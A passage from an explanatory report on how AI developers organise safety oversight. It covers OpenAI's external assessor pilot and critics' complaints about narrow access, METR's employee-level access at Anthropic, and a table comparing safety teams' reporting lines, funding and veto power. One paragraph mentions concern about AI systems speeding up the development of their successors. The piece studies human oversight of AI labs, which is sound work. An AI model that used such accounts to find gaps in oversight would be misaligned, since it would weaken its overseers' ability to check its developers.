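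OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period usually makes a person wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. Without one, an assessor's staff might go easy on a company that might soon hire them. But a waiting period for individuals would do little if the company bought the assessor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of Goodfire's independence, but Mowshowitz still thought its part of the programme looked more like contract work than assessment, since it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers.

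Critics mostly objected that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems before anyone writes a formal report. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

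Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but concluded that it did not meet the September pledge. In early December Apollo, one of the assessors, complained that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The pilot had months left, so OpenAI could still widen access.

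Anthropic appears to have gone further with one assessor, METR. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October that METR's researchers would get employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. In November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. NPR reports that the assessment alarmed people who fear AI systems building their successors. Outside assessors can therefore make uncomfortable findings public, but METR has no more power than the others to stop Anthropic from acting on its plans.

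### Comparing the teams

These groups differ in more than their distance from the engineers.

| Group | Whom it answers to | Access | Money | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's panel, 2016–18 | Nobody at DeepMind, but DeepMind could end it | Staff and documents | A budget from DeepMind | None |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–24 | OpenAI's research leaders | Inside the company | A promised share of computing power, reportedly not delivered | None known |
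| OpenAI's Preparedness staff since July 2026 | The head of safety, within a merged research and safety group | Inside the company | No protected fund made public | The head of safety can veto a training run |
| Google's responsibility staff since September 2026 | Global affairs | Probably more distant than before | Not public | Not public |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Its own management | What OpenAI approves | No fee, with computing paid for by OpenAI | None |

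Critics objected when OpenAI moved safety staff closer to its researchers, and people inside Google objected when Google moved its own safety staff further from researchers. These objections are consistent if the concern is whom the safety staff report to. A head of research wants to build the next model and a head of lobbying wants fewer rules, so either may find a safety warning inconvenient. Penhallow could avoid both conflicts of interest by having its medical safety staff sit with the dosing engineers but report to the board.

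The table also helps explain why OpenAI's training veto may matter more than the argument over the Preparedness team's name. OpenAI's September guidelines let the head of safety stop a training run, which the Preparedness team could not do in 2024. If Jain's staff can bring a problem to Jain in time, and Jain can refuse a run without losing the job, the new structure could be stronger than the old one in practice as well as on paper. The dismissals in October make it less certain that Jain could refuse a run and keep the job.

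In the documented cases, DeepMind's panel closed, three researchers lost their jobs, and Superalignment's leaders left a team that reportedly never got the computing power it was promised. No public evidence connects any of these moves to a dangerous product. This is weak reassurance, because an organization can go for years without an accident while its safety checks get worse, as NASA did before the *Columbia* accident.

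The public record is also lopsided because reporters write about a safety team when a company breaks it up or its leader resigns, but seldom when it quietly persuades someone to delay a launch. A developer that moved its safety staff next to its engineers and made better decisions as a result might never appear in the news. To tell whether a move helped, outsiders would need to know how many delays the team requested and how many were granted, both before and after the move.
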